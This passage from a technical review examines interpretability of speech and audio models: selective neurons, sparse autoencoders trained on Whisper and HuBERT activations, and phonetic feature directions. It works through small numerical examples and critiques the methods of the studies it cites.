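| Female | 4.10 | 18.58 |

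Each set mattered much more for its own group, which is good evidence that the neurons carry information specific to that group. But the model did not completely lose the ability to identify female speakers, as the paper's introduction suggests. The result may also be weaker in the original model, because training on speaker identification made the gender and pitch groups considerably tighter.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues removed about 80% of the neurons from the original MelHuBERT and continued its training. The model recognised phones, identified speakers and reconstructed pitch better when they kept the property neurons than when they kept the neurons with the largest weights. However, the remaining neurons could have taken on new functions during the further training.

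### Individual speakers and other sounds

The same method works badly for finding neurons that represent a particular speaker. Suppose four neurons represent 16 speakers by being on or off in different combinations. Each neuron is then active for eight speakers, so step 4 removes all four, although together they identify every speaker. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the number of neurons found falls as the number of groups rises.

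Researchers studying MelHuBERT automatically sorted voices into just two clusters, based on a compact numerical summary of each recording. One cluster was 97% male and the other 90% female, so the voice neurons they found may largely be gender neurons. They also used three clusters of speech sounds, which roughly separated vowels from consonants. When they removed about 70% of the model's neurons in one step, accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 64.0% to 54.1% if they kept the neurons with the largest weights, but only to 63.0% if they kept the neurons for the voice and sound clusters. This advantage shrank to 1.6 percentage points when they removed neurons gradually and retrained the model along the way. Keeping the cluster neurons hardly helped phone recognition with either procedure.

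Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, used a method that does not require a neuron to respond to only one group. They studied M2D, a general audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons that learned from unlabelled sound. For each neuron, they calculated the share of clips in each class that produced a positive activation, and rescaled these shares to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

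H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the rescaled share for class c. With three classes, shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and equal shares give 1.10, so a low value means the neuron is selective. The researchers kept the 1% or 2% of neurons with the lowest entropy and then chose those most often active for each class. Some neurons will always be in the lowest 1%, so being chosen this way is, by itself, weak evidence that a neuron is selective.

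The neurons that Kawamura and colleagues selected as responding to women's voices in recordings of celebrities overlapped mainly with those selected for women's voices in recordings of actors, and the same held for men. A network with the same architecture but trained on labelled sounds showed almost no such overlap. Neurons for musical pitch also overlapped between two collections of synthesiser notes, especially in the lowest and highest octaves.

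Everyday sounds gave less consistent results. Cough neurons in one dataset overlapped more with the other dataset's dog neurons than with its cough neurons. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that some coughs and barks sound alike. A neuron that responds to both could seem polysemantic to someone who classifies sounds by source, even though it responds to one kind of sound.

Silencing 22 neurons in M2D that the classes "angry" and "happy" shared made a classifier that used M2D's output less accurate on both emotions. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, report a similar result for three models that answer questions about audio. Silencing the neurons for one emotion mainly impaired recognition of that emotion, and amplifying them pushed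 the models' answers towards it. These models combine an audio encoder with a language model, so a neuron that changes the answer may be in the language model rather than the encoder.

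## Training a sparse autoencoder on audio frames

Some of Whisper's neurons respond to several sounds, and single coordinates of the residual stream are rarely interpretable, so researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find more interpretable directions. The audio model's weights stay fixed during this training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Aparin and colleagues define the SAE with two equations, in which x is the activation at one frame:

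f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the SAE's encoder, which is distinct from Whisper's audio encoder. It computes one number for each feature in the dictionary, adds an offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the numbers to zero. The entries of f are the features' activations at that frame. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x.

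Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λΩ(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises many or large entries in f. Some SAEs omit this penalty because σ already limits the number of active features.

For Whisper small, x has 768 numbers and the SAE that Aparin and colleagues chose has 6,144 features, so it needs about 9.4 million weights. A set of 12 SAEs, one per layer, has 113 million, more than the 95 million in all of HuBERT BASE. Each SAE describes a single layer and does not show how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Related networks called transcoders are meant to show this.

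### One frame in small numbers

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has four features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (−0.8, 0.6). The SAE's encoder uses the same directions, and all offsets are zero. For a frame with the activation (1.2, 1.6), the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction.

| | A | B | C | D | Reconstruction |
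|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0 | (2.4, 3.2) |
| Only the largest | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | (1.2, 1.6) |

Keeping all the values makes the reconstruction twice as large as it should be, because C overlaps with A and B and the same content is counted twice. Keeping only C reconstructs the frame perfectly, but so does using A at 1.2 and B at 1.6 without C. Both options have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity rule is needed to favor one feature over two.

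The oldest rule is the L1 penalty, which sets Ω(f) to the sum of the activations. In the example, the penalty is 2.0λ for C alone and 2.8λ for A and B together, which pushes training towards using C. The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. If λ is 0.1, the correct value of 2.0 for C gives a loss of 0.2. A value of 1.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, for a total loss of 0.1975, so training moves the activation below its correct value.

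### Four ways to enforce sparsity

SAE variants differ mainly in σ and sometimes in the penalty, as *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) explains.

| Variant | Features that stay active | What researchers choose |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | All with positive values | The weight λ of the penalty |
| TopK | The k largest at each frame | k |
| BatchTopK | The k × n largest across n frames | The average number per frame, k |
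| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | The weight of a penalty on the number active |

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged. Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, explain that its inventors combined it with a penalty on the number of active features to avoid the L1 penalty's effect on the size of activations. TopK controls the number of active features directly, but it forces every frame to use the same number.

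BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between frames, as long as it averages k across the batch. Suppose that k is 1 and a batch has two frames, one with the values 2.0, 1.7 and 0.1 and the other with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps the largest value in each frame, 2.0 and 0.3, while BatchTopK keeps the two largest in the batch, 2.0 and 1.7. This seems well suited to audio, where one frame may contain a voice over music and another only silence. Aparin and colleagues tried TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU and found BatchTopK slightly better on both reconstruction and sparsity.

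### Earlier dictionaries for Whisper

Reid trained an SAE on the output of block 2 of Whisper tiny in 2023. Sadov repeated the experiment in 2024 and added dictionaries for larger models. He specified the blocks in notes published as ksadov.

| Model and block | Variant | Features | Compared with width | Training audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, block 2 | L1 | 200 | 0.5 times | Audiobooks |
| Tiny, block 2 | TopK | At least 5,156 | At least 13 times | Audiobooks |
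| Large-v3, block 16 | L1 | At least 36,619 | At least 28 times | Audiobooks |
| Large-v1, block 16 | TopK | At least 17,968 | At least 14 times | AudioSet, a collection of everyday sounds |

The minimum dictionary sizes follow from the highest feature numbers that Sadov mentions. His smallest dictionary has fewer features than the 384 dimensions of the activations it describes. Under the superposition hypothesis, the method is meant to separate more features than there are dimensions, which a dictionary this small cannot do. Sadov considers 200 entries too few, and found that entries in a dictionary of that size tend to combine similar-sounding phonemes.

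He found that L1 dictionaries usually had lower reconstruction error, but TopK training was more stable. On AudioSet, every L1 run eventually produced NaNs ("not a number" values), which made further training impossible, whereas the TopK runs converged. He does not identify the cause and did not search thoroughly for good settings, so a different λ or a lower learning rate might have prevented the failures. Because the four dictionaries differ in model, size, variant and data, we cannot attribute differences between their features to any one of these factors.

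### Dead features

The TopK dictionary for Whisper tiny also had many dead features, which never activated. A feature that never ranks among the k largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for updating it. Sadov cites work on language models in which up to 90% of features died without countermeasures.

The usual way to reduce the number of dead features is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains them to reconstruct the part of the activation that the SAE missed, x − x̂. Outside audio, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a BatchTopK SAE had 286 dead features without AuxK and none with it, at almost the same reconstruction quality. But Sadov used AuxK for Whisper tiny and still had many dead features.

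Researchers also define dead features differently. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) calls a feature dead if it has not fired for 5,000 training steps, or about 20 million activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a threshold of one million activations and reports no dead features. At Whisper's frame rate, one million frames last 5.6 hours, so a working feature for a sound that occurs once in ten hours could count as dead by the shorter criterion.

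### The AudioSAE recipe

In AudioSAE, the most systematic study of SAEs for speech encoders, Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on every encoder layer of several models. They analysed the SAEs for Whisper small and HuBERT BASE in detail.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | All 12 in each model |
| Dictionary | 768 dimensions expanded 8 times, to 6,144 features |
| Sparsity | BatchTopK with k = 50, or 0.8% of the features |
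| Loss | Squared reconstruction error only, without AuxK |
| Input | Each activation rescaled to length 1 |
| Batch | 2,500 frames |
| Training | 200,000 steps with the Adam algorithm |
| Learning rate | 0.0002, falling to zero over the last 40,000 steps |

The amount of audio follows from the batch size and the number of steps:

2,500 frames × 200,000 steps = 500 million frames

500 million frames ÷ 50 frames per second = 10 million seconds, or about 2,800 hours

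The appendix also mentions a sparsity coefficient that rises over the first 10,000 steps. Its role is unclear because the loss has no sparsity penalty for it to multiply.

### How the training data shapes the dictionary

The frames came from roughly 1,100 hours of speech (about 40%), 1,250 hours of music (45%) and 420 hours of other sounds (15%). Aparin and colleagues drew recordings from 14 collections and gave each collection a weight. A collection's chance of selection depended on its weight multiplied by its number of recordings. A 50,000-hour set of audiobooks had a weight of 0.1, while an 11-hour collection of emotional speech had a weight of 6. They also mixed noise into the training audio with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%.

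The mixture of training audio matters because training minimises the average error over all frames. A feature for coughs reduces the error only in frames that contain a cough. If such frames are rare, the SAE may reconstruct them poorly and learn a feature for something more common instead. Aparin and colleagues gave high weights to collections of non-speech sounds so that the dictionary would include features for them.

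As a result, the number of features for each kind of sound does not directly measure what Whisper represents. A dictionary may have more features for music than for speech partly because it was trained on more music. Training a second dictionary on the same layer with the proportions reversed would show how much the training mixture affects these counts, but Aparin and colleagues report no such comparison.

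### Repetition, padding and the unit of measurement

The 500 million training frames contain far fewer than 500 million different examples. A phoneme often lasts 60 to 100 milliseconds, so three to five consecutive frames may describe nearly the same sound. In music, a held note can fill a hundred frames.

Aparin and colleagues filled a memory buffer with 250,000 frames, about 83 minutes of audio, and drew each batch from it at random. A batch of 50 consecutive seconds from one recording would contain many near-identical frames and represent only one voice or one song. It is also safer to split training and test data by recording, because if neighbouring frames are divided between the two sets, the SAE is tested on near copies of frames it was trained on.

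Silence and padding are a particular problem with Whisper, which pads every recording shorter than 30 seconds to that length. When Aparin and colleagues compared features on 500 LibriSpeech recordings, they counted 749,450 frames, or almost exactly 30 seconds per recording. LibriSpeech recordings usually last around ten seconds, so about two-thirds of these frames were probably padding.

Padding can also change which features count as active during speech. In that comparison, Aparin and colleagues applied BatchTopK to one recording at a time, keeping an average of 50 features per frame. A recording with 500 frames of speech and 1,000 of padding would therefore have 75,000 activations to distribute. If each padding frame uses ten, 65,000 remain for the speech, an average of 130 per frame. Without padding, the same speech would average 50 per frame. The length of the silence after the speech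 could therefore determine whether a feature is active at a given moment in it.

A follow-up paper, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), describes the same dictionaries as having exactly 50 active features per frame. However, they use BatchTopK, which sets only the average to 50, whereas TopK would activate exactly 50 in every frame.

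Researchers must also decide whether to score a feature per frame or per clip. A feature that activates in one frame of every ten-second clip is active in 0.2% of frames but 100% of clips. Clip scores can be calculated in several ways. If a feature's activations over five frames are 0, 0, 4, 2 and 0, the maximum is 4, the average is 1.2, and the average of the non-zero values is 3. A brief click can produce a high maximum, while the average tends to be higher for sounds that last. Aparin and colleagues used the maximum, whereas the follow-up used the average of the non-zero values, so the two sets of clip scores are not directly comparable.

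Some researchers average the activations over time before they train the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) did this with recordings of professional singers, using HuBERT and three other models. Plantinga and colleagues used a weighted average of Whisper small's output to study Parkinson's disease, with one vector per clip and a dictionary of 64 features. Averaging suits properties that last throughout a recording, such as a singing technique or a speech disorder, but not phonemes, because it merges all the phonemes in a clip into one vector. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one group of researchers averaged over whole utterances in one study and switched to individual frames in a later one.

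### Sparsity against reconstruction

An SAE with more active features per frame can reconstruct activations more accurately, but each frame becomes harder to interpret. Aparin and colleagues tested averages of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200 active features, with dictionaries 8 and 32 times the model's width. They chose 50 features and an eightfold expansion as the best compromise between accuracy, sparsity and size.

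The larger dictionary, with 24,576 features, reconstructed activations no better overall than the smaller one. For HuBERT, the smaller dictionary was slightly better when few features were active. The larger dictionary had more live features, meaning features that activated at least once over a set number of steps, but they made up a smaller share of its total. Across the settings that Aparin and colleagues tested, the number of live features was at least twice the model's width. For a dictionary of 6,144 features, this means only that at least 25% were live.

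Their data imply a higher minimum share of live features for some layers. On LibriSpeech, 4,650 of the features for Whisper's last layer activated in largely the same frames as a feature from halfway through training. A feature that never activates cannot match in this way, so at least 76% were live. For layer 7, the highest count on any of three collections was 1,923, so the minimum is only 31%. These SAEs were trained without AuxK, which might have kept more features live.

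Reconstruction error alone does not show whether an SAE has kept the information a task needs, and details that don't matter for one task may matter for another. In the singing study, error generally grew as the researchers allowed fewer active features, but a classifier still recognised singing techniques about as well as before. For a model of everyday sounds, accuracy held up until 95% of the 2,048 features were inactive but dropped sharply at 99%, when only 20 were active.

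### Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

A more direct test is to run Whisper with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and see how the transcript changes. Aparin and colleagues did this for one layer of Whisper small, which they describe as the last layer in one place and the eighth in another. On clearly read English audiobooks, WER rose from 5.1% to 5.2%, so the reconstruction preserved nearly everything needed to transcribe this kind of speech. The test was easy because the SAE's training data included similar audiobooks.

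The follow-up tested more languages and a larger model. The figures below are averages over layers, without steering. Chinese uses the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of words.

| Test | Small, original | Small, reconstructed | Large-v3, original | Large-v3, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear English audiobooks, WER | 3.50% | 3.67% | 2.11% | 6.55% |
| Harder English audiobooks, WER | 10.28% | 8.94% | 4.02% | 10.06% |
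| Other read English, WER | 9.60% | 8.81% | 5.75% | 11.55% |
| Read Chinese, CER | 21.96% | 30.43% | 9.29% | 19.09% |
| Mandarin (AISHELL-1), CER | 26.98% | 36.04% | 10.54% | 21.05% |

For Whisper small, the reconstruction had little effect on results for clear English and improved them on the two harder English tests. Results for Chinese became considerably worse. Aparin, Popov and colleagues think this is probably because the SAE's training data contained no Chinese speech. Whisper learned from many languages, so an SAE trained mainly on English can miss information that the model represents and uses.

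For large-v3, the error rate on clear English tripled. When the researchers both replaced and steered the activation, WER on clear English was only 2.27% at layer 26 and 2.38% at layer 32, so other layers must account for most of the increase. The models may also not match, since the original paper lists SAEs for large-v3-turbo, while the follow-up names large-v3. If the researchers trained the dictionaries on one model and applied them to the other, some loss of accuracy would be expected.

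Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can also change Whisper's behaviour on recordings without speech. In the original study, Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection of speech whenever the no-speech probability of Whisper small fell below 0.5 on such a recording. The replacement lowered the false detection rate from 51% to 36% on a collection of background noise, but only from 33% to 31% on a second collection and from 27% to 24% on a third. Experiments that change a feature should therefore use the unchanged reconstruction as their baseline, so that they don't attribute the SAE's own effect to the feature.

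### Why EnCodec did not become sparse

Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on EnCodec, a neural audio codec that compresses sound into codes and reconstructs the sound from them. The SAE had about as many live features as EnCodec's vectors have dimensions. They concluded that the representation was not sparse enough and left EnCodec out of their analysis.

The standard version of EnCodec produces vectors with 128 dimensions. If the SAE had about 128 features and k were again 50, an average frame would activate around 40% of them. The dictionary would have no more features than the vectors have dimensions, and each feature would be active too often to identify a particular sound.

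Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) had similar difficulty with an L1 penalty in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*. Depending on the settings, 55% to 95% of the features were inactive for EnCodec, compared with 99.3% to 99.9% for WavTokenizer, another codec. Even when 95% are inactive, a dictionary of 16,384 features still has about 800 active at once.

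These figures do not prove that EnCodec's representation is inherently dense. The effect of an L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations, so the same λ can give different sparsity for two codecs. Paek and colleagues also rescale the features' activations to a standard size after computing the penalty. The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations together, with almost no effect on the reconstruction and without turning any feature off.

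EnCodec's frames need more active features than Whisper's, possibly because a codec must preserve enough detail to reproduce the sound, whereas Whisper can discard whatever does not help it transcribe. Neither group tested this explanation. Paek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on SAE features from EnCodec and two other audio models, and the classifiers identified pitch with 75% to 87% accuracy. When they adjusted EnCodec's features to change a recording's pitch, loudness or brightness, the other two properties stayed largely the same.

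## Features for phonemes and articulation

A sparse autoencoder is useful to researchers only if its features correspond to recognisable properties of sound. Phonemes are natural candidates because most of the neurons Reid labelled in Whisper tiny seemed to respond to one speech sound or a few similar ones.

### Labelling features with phonemes

To label features, Aparin and colleagues needed to know which phoneme the speaker was saying at each frame. They used forced alignment, in which a program looks up the phonemes of each word in a recording's transcript and works out when each one starts and ends in the audio. They aligned 1,000 recordings from LibriTTS, a collection of English audiobooks. A feature received a phoneme's label if that phoneme filled more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. For example, a feature active in 120 frames of "m", 50 of "n" and 30 of vowels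 would be labelled "m".

The labels were tested on 1,000 LibriTTS recordings, using the last layer of each model. A frame counted as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper small and 0.89 for HuBERT BASE.

This is a lenient test, because dozens of features may be active in a frame and wrong labels carry no penalty. Suppose that each frame has 50 active features, the average for these dictionaries, and that each feature has one of 39 phoneme labels chosen at random. The probability that at least one label is right is then:

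1 − (38/39)⁵⁰ = 73%

With 100 active features, which is possible during speech if a recording contains a lot of padding, the probability is 93%. The real chance level is probably lower, because some features have no label and Aparin and colleagues counted only activations above a threshold. They don't report accuracy with shuffled labels, which would show how much of the 0.92 comes from having many features active at once. A stricter test would allow one answer per frame, such as the label of the most active feature.

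The alignment is also imperfect. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same alignment program's boundaries with hand-marked ones in TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences. Even with the correct transcript, the program scored 82.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect, counting boundaries within 20 milliseconds as correct. Some frames near the edges of phonemes therefore probably have the wrong label.

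The majority rule also favours features for phonemes and misses many features for articulation (how the speaker makes a sound). For example, a feature for closed lips would be active during "p", "b" and "m". If each sound filled a third of its active frames, the feature would receive no label, although it responds to a single property.

### Removing the letter "A"

Aparin and colleagues also examined whether HuBERT's features separate one vowel from another. They used recordings of five speakers saying the names of English letters, and analysed A, E, I, O and U. Their procedure had three steps:

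1. Rank the 6,144 features by how well each distinguishes the target letter from the other vowels. The measure, called the Fisher score, is high when a feature's values differ greatly between the two groups but little within each group.
2. Train a simple classifier, logistic regression, to recognise the letters from the features.
3. Remove the highest-ranked features, retrain the classifier, and repeat.

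They also ran the procedure in reverse on layer 9, starting with no features and adding the best ones first. One or two features were enough to distinguish a vowel from the others with high accuracy. But one or two of HuBERT's original coordinates worked as well, so this does not show that the SAE found better units than HuBERT already had.

Removing a vowel took far more features than identifying it. In HuBERT's last layer, "A" remained recognisable until the researchers had removed about 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary. The two results are compatible because many features can each carry enough information to identify the same vowel, so erasing it means removing all of them.

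The other vowels remained recognisable, with Matthews correlation coefficients above 0.75 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing), until more than 27% of the features, or about 1,660, were removed. This is some evidence that the features for "A" are separate from those for other vowels. The paper's abstract combines the two percentages into the claim that erasing a concept requires removing "only 19-27% of features". In the experiment, "A" disappeared at 19%, and 27% was the point at which recognition of the other vowels began to suffer.

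### Why the number of features depends on the classifier

The 1,152 figure comes from a classifier trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With the standard penalty, removing only 160 to 400 features (about 3% to 6%) had a similar effect.

The penalty stops the classifier from using faint differences. Suppose a feature has a value of 0.01 for "A" and 0 for every other vowel. It identifies "A" perfectly, but the classifier needs a weight of about 500 to turn that difference into a confident prediction. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so a regularised classifier doesn't use the feature.

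Aparin and colleagues prefer the classifier without a penalty for this reason, but they acknowledge that training it was numerically unstable because there were more features than training recordings. This imbalance can also lead a classifier to fit accidental patterns in the training data and then fail on new recordings.

The larger number, 1,152, is still the safer one. If a classifier recognises "A" in recordings it was not trained on, the remaining features must contain information about "A". If it fails, it may have missed information that is still there, so even 1,152 could be too low. But the training and test recordings came from the same five people, so some of the remaining information may be specific to their voices.

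The SAE does seem to concentrate vowel information somewhat. With the penalty, Aparin and colleagues had to remove more of HuBERT's 768 original coordinates than SAE features, although the dictionary is eight times larger. They contrast their results with those from language models, where other researchers have removed concepts such as gender or occupation using only tens of features. They attribute the difference to redundancy and the distributed nature of speech information. Differences in the classifiers and in the standard for successful removal could also contribute.

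The recordings may explain some of the redundancy. The name of the letter "A" is the vowel in "day", which glides from one tongue position to another, and the name of "U" begins with a "y" sound. Features for the start, middle and end of a letter's name could each help identify the letter. Short, steady vowels might require removing fewer features.

### Affricates and stops in HuBERT large

In a smaller study, *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) looked for features that respond to whole classes of speech sounds. Parra trained an SAE on the last MLP layer of a large version of HuBERT that had been fine-tuned on transcribed speech, so the features may partly reflect learning to transcribe. The activations have 1,024 values per frame, the width of the MLP's output, so they are not the activations of the MLP's individual neurons.

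| Setting | Parra | Aparin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | HuBERT large, further trained on transcripts | HuBERT BASE and Whisper small |
| Features | 4,096 | 6,144 |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty, about 3% active | BatchTopK, 0.8% active |
| Training audio | 762,438 frames of read English, about 4.2 hours | About 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds |

Parra selected the features whose activations varied most and averaged each one's activation over all frames of each class of sound. Features 385, 2026, 3233 and 3623 were most active during affricates ("ch" and "j" in English). Others were more active during stops, such as "p" and "t", than during vowels. Features 170, 1627 and 3320 were active across all classes, and Parra describes them as polysemantic.

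That description may be wrong, because a feature that responds only to loudness or to a low voice would be active during every class of speech sound too. The averages also don't show how consistently a feature responds. A high average for affricates could come from moderate activation during all of them or very strong activation during a few.

Parra also plotted when ten of the features exceeded their 99th percentile and found short bursts, which he compares to the spikes of biological neurons. The threshold guarantees part of this result, because any feature exceeds its own 99th percentile in only 1% of frames. Those frames will often come in groups because neighbouring frames are similar.

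Parra clustered the frames by their active features. A few clusters corresponded strongly to silence, vowels or stops, while others were mixed. Together with the affricate features, this suggests that the SAE captures some broad classes of sound. Parra examined only a handful of the 4,096 features this closely, so the study cannot show how common such features are.

### Arithmetic with speech sounds

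If a model represents properties of articulation as directions, adding a vector should change one property of a sound. Choi and colleagues tested this in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. "D" and "t" have the same tongue position, but the vocal cords vibrate only for "d". The difference between their vectors should therefore represent voicing, and adding it to the vector for "p" should give "b".

A simple example has one coordinate each for closed lips, a raised tongue tip and voicing:

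| Sound | Lips closed | Tongue tip raised | Voiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "d" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "t" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "p" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "d" − "t" + "p" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the vector for "b". In a real model, these properties would be directions across many coordinates.

To build their analogies, Choi and colleagues used PanPhon, a database that describes each speech sound by 21 properties, such as voicing, nasality and lip rounding. They searched for sets of four sounds in which the first differs from the second in exactly the same properties as the third differs from the fourth. They found 236 sets in English and 468 in 95 other languages, which they reused in their later study of neighbouring sounds. The sets covered 19 of the 21 properties. For each sound, they averaged the model's vectors over all its frames. In the later study, they found that using the middle frame alone works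 as well and often better.

The rule for success was the same in both studies. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For "b", it requires:

similarity("b", other sounds) < similarity("b", "d" − "t" + "p") < similarity("b", another "b")

Each similarity is an average over 1,000 random samples, and Choi and colleagues required the differences to exceed the statistical uncertainty. They tested the same three models, all trained on English. They compared these with two simple descriptions of the frequency spectrum, log-mel spectrograms and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are a compressed form of the spectrogram.

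| Representation | Success on English | Success on 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

On English, HuBERT and WavLM did best in their last layer, and wav2vec 2.0 in a middle layer. In WavLM, vowel analogies first peaked in the early layers, whereas consonant analogies in the other languages peaked later. Choi and colleagues suggest that consonants depend more on the surrounding sounds, so the model needs more layers to collect the relevant information.

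In the other languages, 68% of the analogies contain at least one sound that does not occur in English. WavLM succeeded on nearly all of them, so it must represent many unfamiliar sounds through properties they share with familiar ones. HuBERT did this much less reliably. Unlike HuBERT, WavLM was trained on spontaneous speech as well as audiobooks and learned to remove noise, but we can't tell from the study which difference mattered.

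### How demanding the analogy test is

An analogy can meet the success criterion because the starting sound already resembles the target, even if adding the voicing vector contributes nothing. In the simple example, the similarity between "b" and "p" is 0.71, and the average similarity between "b" and the other three sounds is 0.40. The unchanged vector for "p" would therefore pass the test for "b", because 0.71 lies between 0.40 and 1.

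The low scores for spectrograms don't necessarily rule this out, because they depend heavily on how the researchers prepared the audio. When Choi and colleagues cut out each speech sound before computing MFCCs, the success rate rose from 19% to 67% on English and from 19% to 50% on the other languages, both higher than the rates for wav2vec 2.0. They suspect the improvement comes from adjusting the volume separately for each sound. They also point out that all the MFCC vectors were very similar, so the successful analogies passed by small margins.

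A second test in the same paper avoids the problem by comparing the differences directly. If voicing has its own direction, "d" minus "t" should be roughly parallel to "b" minus "p", and closer to it than to the difference between two mismatched sounds. The speech models again did better than the spectrograms, but their scores were usually highest in the middle layers. The conclusion that analogies work best in the last layer of HuBERT and WavLM therefore depends on the measure.

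The direction also varies between pairs of sounds. Choi and colleagues computed a general vector for each property by averaging over all sounds with and without it. Vectors from a single pair had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees) to the general vector. They think this is because two sounds often differ in several properties. Subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" therefore gives only an approximate voicing vector.

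Even the general vector does not isolate voicing completely. The voiced consonants in its average include "m", "n" and "l", which have no voiceless counterparts in English, so the vector also captures some of the other ways these sounds differ from consonants such as "s" and "t". Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that the vectors for voicing and nasality point in partly similar directions.

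### Adding more or less voicing

To find out whether the length of these vectors matters, Choi and colleagues changed one speech sound within a recording and measured how the audio changed. They added a multiple of a property's vector to each frame of that sound in WavLM's last layer:

new frame = original frame + λ × property vector

A positive λ should strengthen the property and a negative one should weaken it. They then turned the frames back into audio with a vocoder, a separate network they had trained to reconstruct speech from WavLM's vectors. For each of eight properties, they modified 3,000 recordings with λ between −5 and 5 and measured the resulting sound.

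For voicing, they measured the sound's average frequency, weighted by the energy at each frequency. Vibrating vocal cords add energy at low frequencies, so this average should fall as voicing increases, and it did fall gradually as λ rose. The other seven properties also changed the sound in the expected direction, although the effect levelled off in a few cases, such as when a consonant was already voiced.

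Individual examples show what the changes involved:

| Vector | Added to | Effect of increasing λ |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing | "b" | The vocal cords start vibrating earlier, eventually while the lips are still closed |
| Lip rounding | The vowel in "see" | The resonant frequencies fall, as they do when a speaker rounds their lips |
| Stridency (strong hissing) | "b" | The burst disappears and noise above 4,000 hertz increases |
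| Nasality | "b" | The burst weakens and a low murmur appears |

With negative values of λ, voicing in the "b" example started later, as it does in "p". The vector for lip rounding also worked on the vowel in "see", which has no rounded version in English.

This is stronger evidence than the analogy scores because the vectors changed specific, measurable aspects of the sound. Some of the effect could come from the vocoder, which learned from real speech and may turn unusual vectors into familiar sounds, and Choi and colleagues used only one type of vocoder. But when they repeated the procedure with MFCCs, the vectors had little or no consistent effect, so the vocoder does not produce these results from every representation.

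### Phonemes, articulation or acoustic patterns

A feature that is active during "p" might represent the phoneme, a movement of the mouth or a pattern in the sound. These are hard to separate because they usually occur together, but in English the same phoneme can have different sounds. The "p" in "peak" ends with a puff of air, called aspiration. English speakers treat the "p" in "speak" as the same phoneme, although it lacks the puff and sounds much like the "b" in "beak".

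Adding "meek", which also begins with closed lips, gives a test that could distinguish between four possible features:

| What the feature represents | "peak" | "speak" | "beak" | "meek" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phoneme "p" | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Closed lips | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Aspiration | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| A release with little or no aspiration | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |

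Neither Aparin and colleagues nor Parra ran such a test on SAE features. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) ran a similar one with probes on HuBERT BASE in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*. One probe had to group "speak" with "peak", because they share the phoneme "p". Another had to group "speak" with "beak", because the "p" in "speak" sounds like the "b" in "beak". The researchers included equivalent words for "t" and "k". Because a probe could identify "speak" by detecting the "s", they also added a third group of other sounds that follow "s".

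Both probes scored close to perfect in HuBERT's transformer layers, so HuBERT contains both kinds of information. To make the task harder, Martin and colleagues reduced each vector to 16 dimensions. The phoneme probe then did better in the last convolution layers and early transformer layers, while the sound probe improved relative to it in later layers. These relative scores are less certain because all the recordings came from a single speaker, whose "b" may not resemble the "p" in "speak" as closely as usual.

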